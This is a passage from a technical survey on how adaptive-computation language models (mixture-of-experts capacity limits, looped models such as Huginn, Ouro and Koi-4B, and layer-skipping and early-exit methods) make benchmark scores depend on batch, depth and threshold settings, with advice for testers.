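The two-point difference in CORE is weaker evidence than the difference in loss. An Expert Threshold model trained without the initial top-k phase scored 16.87 on CORE, although its test loss was the same 2.844. CORE can therefore differ by three points between models that predict text equally well.

Pool size also affected which tokens received the most computation. In the model with 2,000-token pools, the first token of a text activated about ten experts on average, compared with about two under Expert Threshold routing. The small-pool model also used more experts for tokens with higher loss, while Expert Threshold routing used the most for tokens with intermediate loss. The pool a model trains with can therefore affect whether it appears to use more computation on harder tokens.

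### Other prompts in the same batch

Another way to avoid using later tokens is to rank tokens from different texts against each other. A server that handles 64 requests at once produces 64 new tokens at each step, and a layer can select the highest-scoring ones. Whether a token is selected then depends on the other requests. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when tokens from different sequences are ranked together, a model is deterministic only for the batch as a whole, not for each sequence. Sun and colleagues note that such routing also raises privacy concerns when several customers share a server.

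In GateSkip, other requests in the batch can change how much computation a token receives. *What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a gate on each attention and feed-forward part scores the current tokens. At a budget of 75%, the two lowest-scoring tokens in a batch of eight requests skip the part. A token that ranks sixth is processed, but the same token would skip if a different request in the batch pushed it down to seventh. The set of tokens being ranked also changes whenever another request finishes, because only unfinished answers are included. When a request runs alone, its token either executes a given part or skips it, so no single part can meet a 75% budget.

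Laitenberger and colleagues found that gate scores within a layer differ only slightly, which suggests that small changes in the batch could alter many decisions. Their main experiments varied the budget and the random seed but not the other prompts in the batch, so the effect on benchmark scores remains unmeasured.

### When an expert is full

In many mixture-of-experts models each token chooses its own experts, but tokens can still compete if the experts have a limited capacity. Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022), in *MegaBlocks*, give the usual formula:

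capacity = (number of tokens / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.5, each expert can take 24 tokens. If 30 tokens choose the same expert, the software drops six of them, so they bypass the expert. Gale and colleagues measured how dropping tokens affects training. Compared with an ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with a capacity factor of 1 reduced the loss by 0.15, while one that dropped no tokens reduced it by 0.26. Their software, MegaBlocks, avoids dropping tokens by letting experts process groups of different sizes.

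Software that drops tokens by position is more likely to drop those late in a text or batch. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that their models usually sent a given token, such as a line break, to the same few experts whatever the context. A text with many line breaks could therefore fill those experts early. The models dropped few tokens on text like the training data, even beyond position 1,500, but dropped a large share of the late tokens on multilingual text and instructions. Fine-tuning on conversations did not change this significantly.

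Xue and colleagues' chat model scored 4.69 in the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and 3.26 in the second. They thought dropping probably explained the decline. However, the score of TinyLLaMA, an ordinary transformer without experts, fell slightly further, from 4.08 to 2.54, so the comparison doesn't establish dropping as the cause.

He, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Capacity-Aware Inference*. They imposed capacity limits on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, at test time and averaged its accuracy over eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Without a limit, it scored 64.0%.

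| Capacity factor | Drop the latest tokens | Drop tokens at random | Drop tokens with the lowest router scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60.8% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| 1.5 | 55.1% | 59.1% | 63.1% |
| 1.0 | 51.8% | 53.1% | 61.1% |

At a capacity factor of 1.5, the choice of dropping rule alone changes the average by eight points. Losses on particular tasks can also be larger than the average loss. For the chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dropping the lowest-scoring tokens at a capacity factor of 2.0 reduced the average over nine tests from 69.3% to 68.2%. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, while its MMLU score stayed at 57.3%.

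He and colleagues point out that if the software drops tokens by position, shuffling the sequences in a batch can change which ones it drops. Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens removes this dependence, but a token's rank still depends on which other prompts are in the batch. The researchers applied the limits separately on each device, so how the software divides a batch among devices can also matter. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling the batch or of changing the other prompts in it.

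The problem doesn't affect every mixture-of-experts model, because many drop no tokens at test time. Developers accept some dropping for speed, because the other experts have to wait for the busiest one, which in OLMoE can receive more than seven times the average number of tokens.

### Rounding differences between batches

Batch size can change the output even of an ordinary transformer, where tokens from different prompts never compete. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives about 1.008. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the rounded total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order of additions depends on the shape of the batch.

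Such differences can change an answer even if the model always picks the most probable token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one position where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a one-prompt test with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer. When the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical copies, the answer differed from token 58 onward from the one the model gave when the prompt ran alone. Batches of 32 and 128 copies, and a mixed batch of 128, reproduced the original answer. The test shows that batch size can change an answer, but not how often it does.

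Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, while MATH500 has 500.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
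|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

In BF16, the length of the reasoning model's answers to AIME problems also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem. Its total computation therefore varied widely even though every token went through the same layers. These figures combine the effects of batch size and hardware, so they don't show the effect of batch size alone.

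In a model that skips layers, rounding could also move a token across a routing cut-off, so that a layer runs when it would otherwise be skipped, or is skipped when it would otherwise run. This could change the token's vector much more than the rounding itself. These experiments used only ordinary transformers, so the results don't measure this effect.

### What a tester should fix and report

A result from a model with competitive routing is reproducible only if the tester keeps several settings constant and reports them:

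| Setting | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Routing rule (top-k, cut-off or predictor) | Whether later tokens affect earlier ones, and whether the budget is exact or an average |
| Routing pool | Which tokens compete |
| Capacity and dropping rule | How many tokens lose computation, and which ones |
| Batch size | The size of a batch-wide pool, and rounding |
| Batch order and contents | Which prompts compete, and which tokens come last |
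| Hardware and number format | Rounding, and how the software divides a batch |

When scoring likelihoods, the tester should use the same routing rule the model uses in generation. Otherwise, the score reflects routing that the model cannot use when it generates text.

To measure batch dependence, a tester can run the same questions several times in shuffled order, and then at another batch size. If rounding might explain the variation, repeating some runs in 32-bit arithmetic helps show how much of it remains when rounding errors are smaller. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single run in which the model always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, they recommend doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars.

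Some designs, such as Expert Threshold routing and AVERT, need fewer of these controls because other prompts do not compete for the same places. AVERT makes its routing decisions within each request. For a design such as GateSkip, testing each question alone would remove the influence of other prompts, but it would also remove the ranking that the method relies on. The tester should instead use batches like those the model will process in deployment, and report how much the score varies between them.

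## How much does a score move when the same model runs at a different depth?

Whoever runs a looped model chooses its depth. Huginn solves none of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with one loop and about 35% with 32 loops. Scores change far less for other models and on other tests, and some fall beyond a certain depth.

### Input block, repeated block, output block

Most looped language models have three parts. An input block processes the text once, a repeated block then runs as many times as the user asks, and an output block turns the result into a prediction. If the three blocks have L_in, L_rec and L_out layers, a token in a run with k loops goes through

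D(k) = L_in + k · L_rec + L_out

layers. Huginn has blocks of two, four and two layers, so 32 loops give 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, start the repeated block from random numbers and feed it the input block's output again at every loop, so that the result depends on the text and not on the random start. Ouro has no separate input or output block and repeats its whole stack.

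Koi-4B, a looped model from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters, has blocks of 14, 24 and 14 layers. Only the middle block repeats, so one to four loops run 52, 76, 100 and 124 layers. These counts are not comparable with Huginn's, because *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counts each attention part and each feed-forward part as a separate layer, whereas a Huginn layer contains both.

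### Koi-4B at one to four loops

Ladhak and colleagues tested a single Koi-4B checkpoint on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and work as an agent. They estimate that it scores 18 with one loop, 26 with two, 28 with three and 29 with four. The estimates come from NVIDIA's own test software, so official scores could differ.

With one loop, Koi-4B matches Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. With two loops, it matches Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has about 6.5 times as many parameters, and with four, it scores three points higher than that model.

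The gains are very uneven across tests, as these scores in percent show:

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 12.1 | 22.9 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17.7 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.9 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 88.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
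| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual knowledge) | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 86.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

The Terminal-Bench score more than doubles, while both measures of factual knowledge barely change. A likely reason is that extra loops reuse the same parameters, so they add computation but no stored facts. Geiping and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Huginn. Its score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact.

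Many looped models do badly at one loop, because they rarely or never run that way in training. Koi-4B's training method, Elastic Latent Recurrence, is meant to prevent this. In its basic form, the repeated block takes the current state sᵢ₋₁ (the token's vector after the previous loop) together with the input block's output, and computes a proposed new state rᵢ. The model then moves part of the way towards the proposal:

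sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ · (rᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)

The model learns the step size βᵢ separately for each token and each number in its vector. A step size of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a step size of 1 replaces it.

Koi-4B ran one loop for the first half of its pretraining. After that, the software picked loop counts from one to four at random, except on a tenth of the processors, chosen in rotation, which always ran one loop. Every update therefore included some one-loop examples, which kept the model usable at one loop.

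Each loop after the first also depends on how far the run has progressed and how many loops it will have in total, so the second loop of a four-loop run does a different calculation from the second loop of a two-loop run. To get the two-loop score, a tester has to run the model with two loops and can't use the output after the second loop of a four-loop run.

At the same loop count, a model's score can also change with how it caches keys and values. Koi-4B normally keeps a separate key-value cache for each loop, which at four loops takes 2.5 times as much memory as at one. Ladhak and colleagues also tried a single cache that each loop overwrites. At four loops, this lowered the score on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, from 68.3% to 65.3%. On most other tests, the change was under two points.

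Time limits also make scores at different depths harder to compare. GDPval, a set of 220 workplace tasks, makes up a fifth of the index, and tasks that run past the deadline receive no rating. With separate caches, one task went unrated at two loops, six at three and 12 at four, so the ratings at each depth cover slightly different sets of tasks.

### The cost of a whole response

More loops make each token more expensive, but Koi-4B also writes fewer tokens. Averaged over eight tests in the index, its responses are 21.8% shorter at two loops than at one, 29.5% shorter at three and 32.7% shorter at four. Multiplying relative length by relative depth gives the number of layer applications in a whole response, compared with one loop:

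| Loops | Layers per token | Relative response length | Relative layer applications per response | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 2 | 76 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 26 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 28 |
| 4 | 124 | 0.67 | 1.61 | 29 |

At four loops, each token goes through 138% more layers, but a whole response needs only 61% more layer applications. Two loops achieve eight points of the 11-point gain with 14% more layer applications.

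The difference in time is smaller still. Ladhak and colleagues estimate that generating a response takes about 6% more time with two loops and 40% more with four. They combined Koi-4B's response lengths with speeds measured on a closely related model that handled one request at a time and generated 128 tokens. Koi-4B's average response length ranged from about 5,600 tokens to over 200,000, depending on the test and loop count, so the time on a busy server could differ.

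The results behind the average also vary widely between tests. On AA-LCR, going from one loop to two raises accuracy from 51.3% to 65.7% and takes about 10% fewer layer applications, because the responses are much shorter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, responses stay almost the same length. Four loops raise the score from 5.9% to 11.9% and take 2.3 times as many layer applications.

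These figures cover only the text the model generates. The model also has to process the prompt at the chosen depth, and in the speed test four loops made the wait for the first token 2.33 times as long. When the prompt is a long document and the answer is one word, shorter responses would save almost nothing.

Ladhak and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as the model replacing written reasoning with internal computation. That fits the results, but a model that fails often may also write more because it retries commands or repeats steps without making progress. This could happen in the long tasks of GDPval and Terminal-Bench, two of the tests where responses shrank most. Each setting was run only once.

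### Gains by task and by prompt

Koi-4B's training included instruction-following and reinforcement learning, which might have changed how it uses extra loops. Ladhak and colleagues also tested a model with the same 52 layers right after pretraining on 1 trillion tokens. Its average over ten tasks was 65.1% at one loop, 70.9% at two, 72.1% at three and 72.4% at four. An ordinary model trained on the same data scored 65.7%.

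The first extra loop produced 79% of the total gain. One possible reason is that later loops received less training. In the part of training with varying depth, 67.5% of examples reached a second loop, but only 22.5% reached a fourth.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| MATH-500 | 69.3% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
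| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.1% | 66.5% | 64.6% | 64.0% |

The GSM8K score rises by 11.8 points and the WinoGrande score by 2.1. HumanEval scores seem to peak at two loops, but the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the drop from 66.5% to 64.0% is a difference of four problems.

The gain from extra loops differs between models. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained in the same way, gained only 2.6 points on MATH-500 from three extra loops, compared with 11.3 for the smaller model. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of depth on one looped model and use the result to correct another's scores.

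Huginn covers a much wider range of depths. Going from one loop to 32 raises its score from 34.9% to 69.9% on ARC-Easy (school science questions with about four options each) and from 47.1% to 93.5% on SciQ, another science test. Its training used random loop counts averaging 32, so it was rarely trained with only one loop.

The gains shrink quickly at higher loop counts. In the HellaSwag results quoted earlier, going from 8 to 16 loops adds 6.1 points, and going from 16 to 32 adds only 0.5.

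Those results come from the survey by Le and colleagues. A table by Geiping and colleagues gives Huginn much lower HellaSwag scores at 8 loops (45.1%, against the survey's 58.5%) and 16 loops (48.7%, against 64.7%), but the same score at 32 loops (65.2%). The table probably mixes two scoring rules, taking answer length into account only at 32 loops. OpenBookQA shows a similar jump in the same table, from 24.0% to 38.8%, and Geiping and colleagues describe HellaSwag as close to its peak after 8 loops. If the table's scores were comparable, going from 16 to 32 loops would add 16.6 points instead of the survey's 0.5.

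The prompt also affects how much depth is useful. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC test, Huginn's accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples. It levelled off at around 20 loops with one example, and at around 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A tester who adds examples but keeps the model at 12 loops, which is enough without them, would therefore underrate it.

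### A budget for each request

AVERT, the layer-skipping method with a separate budget for each request, makes depth adjustable in a model without loops. At every layer after the second, a small router takes the token's vector and the request's budget, computes one score for running the layer and one for skipping it, and chooses the option with the higher score.

The router learns to meet each request's budget because training penalises the gap between that budget and the average share of layers the request's tokens use. It does not count the layers already run. When a token skips a layer, it passes through a small correction network instead and adds no key or value at that layer. In one response with a 60% budget, tokens used 61.3% of the layers on average, with individual tokens using between 2 and 31 of the 32 layers.

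The budget doesn't apply to the prompt or the first two generated positions, which always run at full depth. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 100-token answer and a 40% budget, the answer uses about 41% of its usual layer applications, but the whole request still uses about 95%.

Zheng and colleagues applied AVERT to three of Meta's LLaMA models. Prometheus-2 is a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify.

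| Model | Prometheus-2, 100% | Prometheus-2, 40% | GSM8K, 100% | GSM8K, 40% | IFEval, 100% | IFEval, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.65 | 2.02 | 42.5% | 2.0% | 36.2% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.40 | 2.38 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 27.5% | 15.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2.94 | 1.44 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% |

When its budget is cut from 100% to 40%, LLaMA-3.1-8B drops from about 560 correct answers on GSM8K to about 26, out of 1,319. Its lead over LLaMA-2-7B shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 0.3, or four questions. Math scores may fall most because one wrong step can spoil a whole solution. The training data may also matter, since the routers were trained on general instructions and not on GSM8K.

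The order of these models reverses on the other two tests. LLaMA-3.1-8B leads on Prometheus-2 by 0.25 points at full budget and trails by 0.36 at 40%. The order also reverses on IFEval, so the result doesn't depend on how a model grades answers. Someone who used full-depth scores to choose a model for a service with a tight compute budget would choose the wrong one.

But the reversal belongs to the models in combination with AVERT. Zheng and colleagues ran other skipping methods on the same two models, with these Prometheus-2 scores:

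| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 100% | LLaMA-2-7B, 100% | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40% | LLaMA-2-7B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERT | 3.65 | 3.40 | 2.02 | 2.38 |
| D-LLM | 3.66 | 3.40 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| BUDDY | 3.29 | 3.12 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| AdaSkip | 3.66 | 3.38 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With D-LLM and BUDDY, LLaMA-3.1-8B stays slightly ahead of the other model at 40% depth. With AdaSkip, both models fall almost to the lowest possible grade. LLaMA-3.1-8B's grade at the same nominal 40% depth therefore ranges from 1.01 to 2.02 depending on the method, so the model name and depth alone don't fully describe a system.

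GateSkip ranks tokens across a batch, so the amount of computation also depends on batch size. At a 40% budget, LLaMA-3.1-8B with GateSkip ran the full computation when requests ran alone, 63% of it in batches of two, and about 30% in batches of eight or 16. Its Prometheus-2 score ranged from 3.01 to 1.02 across the batch sizes tested, with the same weights and stated budget.

With AVERT, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score falls faster as the budget shrinks. It is 3.65 at full budget, 3.46 at 75%, 2.89 at 55% and 2.02 at 40%. Cutting the budget from 100% to 75% lowers the score by 0.19 points, while cutting it from 55% to 40% lowers it by 0.87. Testing only at 100% and 75% would give little warning of the larger drop.

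### More loops than in training

AVERT's budgets stay within the range it trained on, but a looped model can also run with more loops than it used in training. Le and colleagues point out that a gain at a higher loop count shows that the model can extrapolate only if that count is outside the trained range. Huginn's gains up to 32 loops don't qualify, because its training often used that many.

Ouro was trained with at most four loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that its scores on standard benchmarks generally improve up to four loops and get worse from five to eight. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran a model for up to 32 loops on the synthetic task of working out the output of a circuit of logical operations. The output has two possible values, so guessing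 gives 50% accuracy.

They also trained small 19-million-parameter models from scratch on a version of the task, again with four loops. Half of these models rescaled each token's vector to a standard size between loops, as Ouro does, and half did not. The figures for the small models are averages over 16 training runs.

| Loops | Ouro-2.6B | Ouro-1.4B | Small models with rescaling | Small models without rescaling |
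|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 59.1% | 71.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 (as in training) | 64.2% | 61.9% | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 55.0% | 77.2% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 59.0% | 53.0% | 61.8% | 98.1% |
| 32 | 58.3% | 52.4% | 58.4% | 93.2% |

Ouro-2.6B scores highest at its trained loop count, then declines slowly. With eight times the computation, its score falls from 64.2% to 58.3%, which removes about 40% of its margin over random guessing. Ouro-1.4B loses about 80% of its margin with the same increase.

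The small models without rescaling avoid this decline, with accuracy staying above 98% at up to four times the number of loops used in training. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the vectors in these models grow from loop to loop, so each further loop changes them proportionally less and the result settles. They did not measure this directly. Removing the rescaling from Ouro after training reduces its accuracy to zero at four loops, because its answer is no longer either of the two permitted values.

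Changing the number of loops can lower or raise a looped model's score. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), which studies the compression of looped models, reports that going from four to six loops lowered accuracy on held-out questions by 3.4 points for Ouro-2.6B and 14.2 points for Ouro-1.4B. On a separate set of 200 questions, Ouro-1.4B did slightly better with two loops (79.5%) than with the four it was trained with (77.0%). In *UpLoop* (2026), adding a fourth loop to a model trained with up to three raised its average score from 58.07% to 58.55%, close to the 58.70% of a model trained with four.

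Training on a range of loop counts makes a model more flexible but raises its loss at any given count. Ladhak and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models at fixed counts from one to five. Each had its lowest loss at its own count and did worse with more or fewer loops. A model trained on all five counts improved steadily from one loop to five, but its loss at every count was higher than that of the model trained for that count alone.

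Models are trained with different numbers of loops, so Viakhirev and colleagues recommend comparing them by the ratio of loops used in testing to loops used in training. They trained one small model with four loops of six layers and another with two loops of 12 layers. At 32 loops, the first scored 90.7% on the circuit task and the second 83.8%, but the first was running at eight times its training loops and the second at 16 times. When the second ran at 16 loops, which matched the first in both ratio and computation, it scored 91.8%. The difference between 90.7% and 91.8% was too small to detect with six training runs of each model.

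In a second task, extra loops also did not help small models solve harder problems than those they were trained on. The models learned to follow one pointer through a list, but when the test required following two, three or four pointers in a row, they scored at most 3%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

### When one score is enough

A single score is one point on a score-compute curve, which plots a test score against the computation used to reach it. It doesn't show how another loop or a smaller compute budget would change the score. If Koi-4B's published index score were just 26, a reader could not tell that the same weights also score 18 and 29 with different amounts of computation.

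A single score is enough to compare accuracy if the curve is flat over the range of depths that people will use. Koi-4B's factual accuracy, for example, stays between 8.1% and 9.3% at every loop count. Huginn's HellaSwag score is nearly flat from 16 to 32 loops, but not from 8 to 16. Even where accuracy is flat, the loop count affects speed, and going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halves Huginn's.

A curve can also look flat because the test cannot detect a change. Koi-4B's MATH-500 score changes by only 0.6 points between two and four loops, but at 97% it has little room to improve. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* reports that Recurrent-OLMo-2, another looped model, keeps its accuracy on GSM8K across loop counts. That test used 100 questions, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. It could miss a difference as large as most of the gains on the ten tasks used to test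 the 52-layer model straight after pretraining.

Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, provide an extreme case. They trained small looped models with four loops and then forced them to stop after one, two or three. The models use Mamba-2 layers, which summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size instead of attending to each token. For the model with 140 million parameters, the average over seven multiple-choice and yes/no tests hardly changed:

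| Loops | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,375 | 37.7% |
| 2 | 12,907 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 465 | 38.1% |
| 4 | 14.7 | 37.8% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gave every token in this 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. At one loop the model's perplexity is higher than that, so it predicts text worse than uniform guessing, yet its average accuracy is the same as at four loops. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because the model scores close to chance on nearly all the tests at every depth.

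Yu and colleagues conclude from these results that different tasks do best at different depths. In the model shown in the table, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) scores highest at one loop, WinoGrande at three and OpenBookQA at four. The scores are so near chance that much of this could be noise. In their 370-million-parameter model, BoolQ rises from 37.83% at two loops to 61.96% at four, which accounts for most of the change in the average. Several other runs score 62.17%, which is exactly 100 minus 37.83. The model was probably giving one answer to nearly every question at two loops and the other answer at four. Huginn and Koi-4B score well above chance on many tests, so their results are better evidence that the useful depth depends on the task.

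A score that stays the same across depths can also mean that the extra loops do nothing. One of Geiping and colleagues' early attempts to train Huginn produced a model with the same perplexity at one loop as at 32, because it had learned not to use the state from the previous loop. A single score would have described that model accurately at any depth, but running it at 32 loops would have wasted the computation in 31 of them.

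## What happens to test results when the model decides for itself when to stop?

When a model has a stopping rule, the tester sets a threshold, and the text determines how many layers or loops each token goes through. The amount of computation is therefore a result of the test, like the score, and it can differ widely between two benchmarks run at the same threshold. A threshold that looks safe by the usual check can also remove most of a model's accuracy.

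### Confidence at an intermediate layer

Early exit needs some way to tell that an intermediate layer's prediction is good enough. CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), the 2022 method mentioned earlier, measures the model's confidence at each token and compares it with a threshold calibrated in advance. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, applied the same idea to existing models without retraining them. For each token, a 28-layer model takes these steps:

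1. It runs the first 14 layers.
2. A readout, which is a small trained matrix, converts the token's vector into the form that the model's output layer expects.
3. The output layer turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.
4. If the highest probability is above the exit threshold, the model outputs that token. Otherwise it runs the other 14 layers and predicts as usual.

The readout learns from the full model's predictions, so it needs no human labels. Kaplan counts an early token as acceptable if it is among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. In a small 24-layer model, predictions from the middle layer were acceptable at most 1.4% of the time without a readout and 61 to 78% with one.

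Other measures of confidence, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities, worked about as well. All of them require the output layer, which scores around 150,000 tokens. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one check takes as much computation as five layers, so checking after every layer would use more computation than it saved.

### Change between loops, and Ouro's exit gate

A looped model can also stop once further loops barely change a token's vector. Huginn's software measures how far each loop moves the vector, relative to the vector's size, and stops when this falls below a threshold. The rule needs no training, but it doesn't seem to carry over to ordinary models. When Kaplan compared the vectors at adjacent layers, the amount of change had almost no correlation with whether an early token was acceptable. A likely reason is that each layer of an ordinary model does a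 different calculation, whereas a loop repeats the same one and can settle on a result.

Ouro instead has a learned exit gate. After loop t, the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, assuming that the token has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

CDF(n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the token stops at the first loop where this cumulative probability reaches the threshold, q. Suppose that the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 after the first three loops. The cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.84, and the fourth and last loop always brings the total to 1. The token stops after two loops if q is 0.4, after three if q is 0.8 and after four if q is 0.9.

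*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes how the developers trained the gate in two stages. During pretraining, the model makes a prediction after every loop, and the gate's probabilities weight each loop's loss. Deeper loops predict better, so the gate assigns them more probability, which gives them more training and improves them further. This can continue until every token uses all four loops. To prevent this, the developers added a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the probability over several loops.

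They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to judge whether another loop was worthwhile. Its target for the probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where I is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the loss (zero if the loss rose) and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With no improvement at all, w is still 0.44. A gate that learned this target exactly would therefore give only a 56% chance of stopping after a useless loop, and two useless loops in a row would bring the cumulative probability to 0.81. At a threshold of 0.9, the model would carry on. So q controls depth, but it is not the probability that the answer is right, and a threshold of 0.7 for Ouro has nothing in common with a threshold of 0.7 in Kaplan's method.

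### Missing cache entries

Early exit leaves gaps in the key-value cache. These gaps are harmless if every token stops after layer 14, because the layers above it never run, but they matter when depth varies and a later token goes through all 28 layers.

Kaplan fills in the skipped layers' missing keys and values with an established approximation. The software multiplies the vector from layer 14 by each skipped layer's key and value matrices, as if those layers would have left the vector unchanged.

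Looped models have simpler options because every loop uses the same weights. The software can copy the keys and values from a token's last loop into the slots for the loops it skipped, or it can keep a single slot that each loop overwrites. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* tests how well two models tolerate shared slots on GSM8K:

| Cache | Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops | Huginn, 16 loops |
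|---|---|---|
| A separate slot for each loop | 78.1% | 30.9% |
| One slot for the first loop, one for all the others | 72.4% | 32.8% |
| One slot for all loops | 0.2% | 32.5% |

No token stopped early in these runs, so the cache alone accounts for the collapse. Ouro's developers had reported 78.9% with a single cache slot, perhaps because they shared slots only while generating and kept separate slots for the prompt. A low score for a stopping rule may therefore reflect how the software handles the cache, so a tester should report the cache handling along with the rule's score.

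Server load can also affect test results. When memory runs short, some servers discard a request's cache and later rebuild it by processing the text at full depth, as they would a prompt. Tokens that originally stopped early then get different keys and values, which could change the rest of the answer.

### Computation that depends on the test set

Kaplan compared seven kinds of text, with 60 prompts for each. The main results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model with an early exit at layer 14. For each kind, Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the tokens that stopped early were acceptable. The table also shows how many tokens stopped early and the average number of layers per token, excluding the confidence check.

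| Kind of text | Threshold needed | Tokens stopping early | Average layers per token | Tokens stopping early at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 14.5 | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 66.9% | 18.6 | 30.0% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% | 20.0 | 21.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 24.9 | 9.1% |
| The same, with a fixed instruction | 0.91 | 19.2% | 25.3 | 8.4% |
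| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% | 23.9 | 18.2% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 26.9 | 7.6% |

At the same nominal fidelity, the model skips 48% of its layer applications on arithmetic and 4% on Chinese explanations. A developer who measured the savings on an arithmetic benchmark and advertised them for a general assistant would be promising savings that most users would never get. Using the arithmetic threshold of 0.30 for all text would preserve more of the savings, but too many of the tokens produced by early exit would be unacceptable on the other kinds of text.

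A model that uses one threshold for all seven kinds of text needs the strictest of their thresholds, 0.98. Even on arithmetic, it then saves only half as much computation as it would with a threshold set for arithmetic alone. So the savings on a given task depend on what else the developer expects users to ask.

The thresholds differ because the same confidence doesn't mean the same reliability. Among the tenth of tokens with the highest confidence in the small 24-layer model, Kaplan found that 99% were acceptable in arithmetic but only 92% in English prose. Language mattered more than any other factor in the comparison. The Chinese prompts cover the same 60 topics as the English ones, which rules out subject matter as the cause, although no native speaker reviewed the translations.

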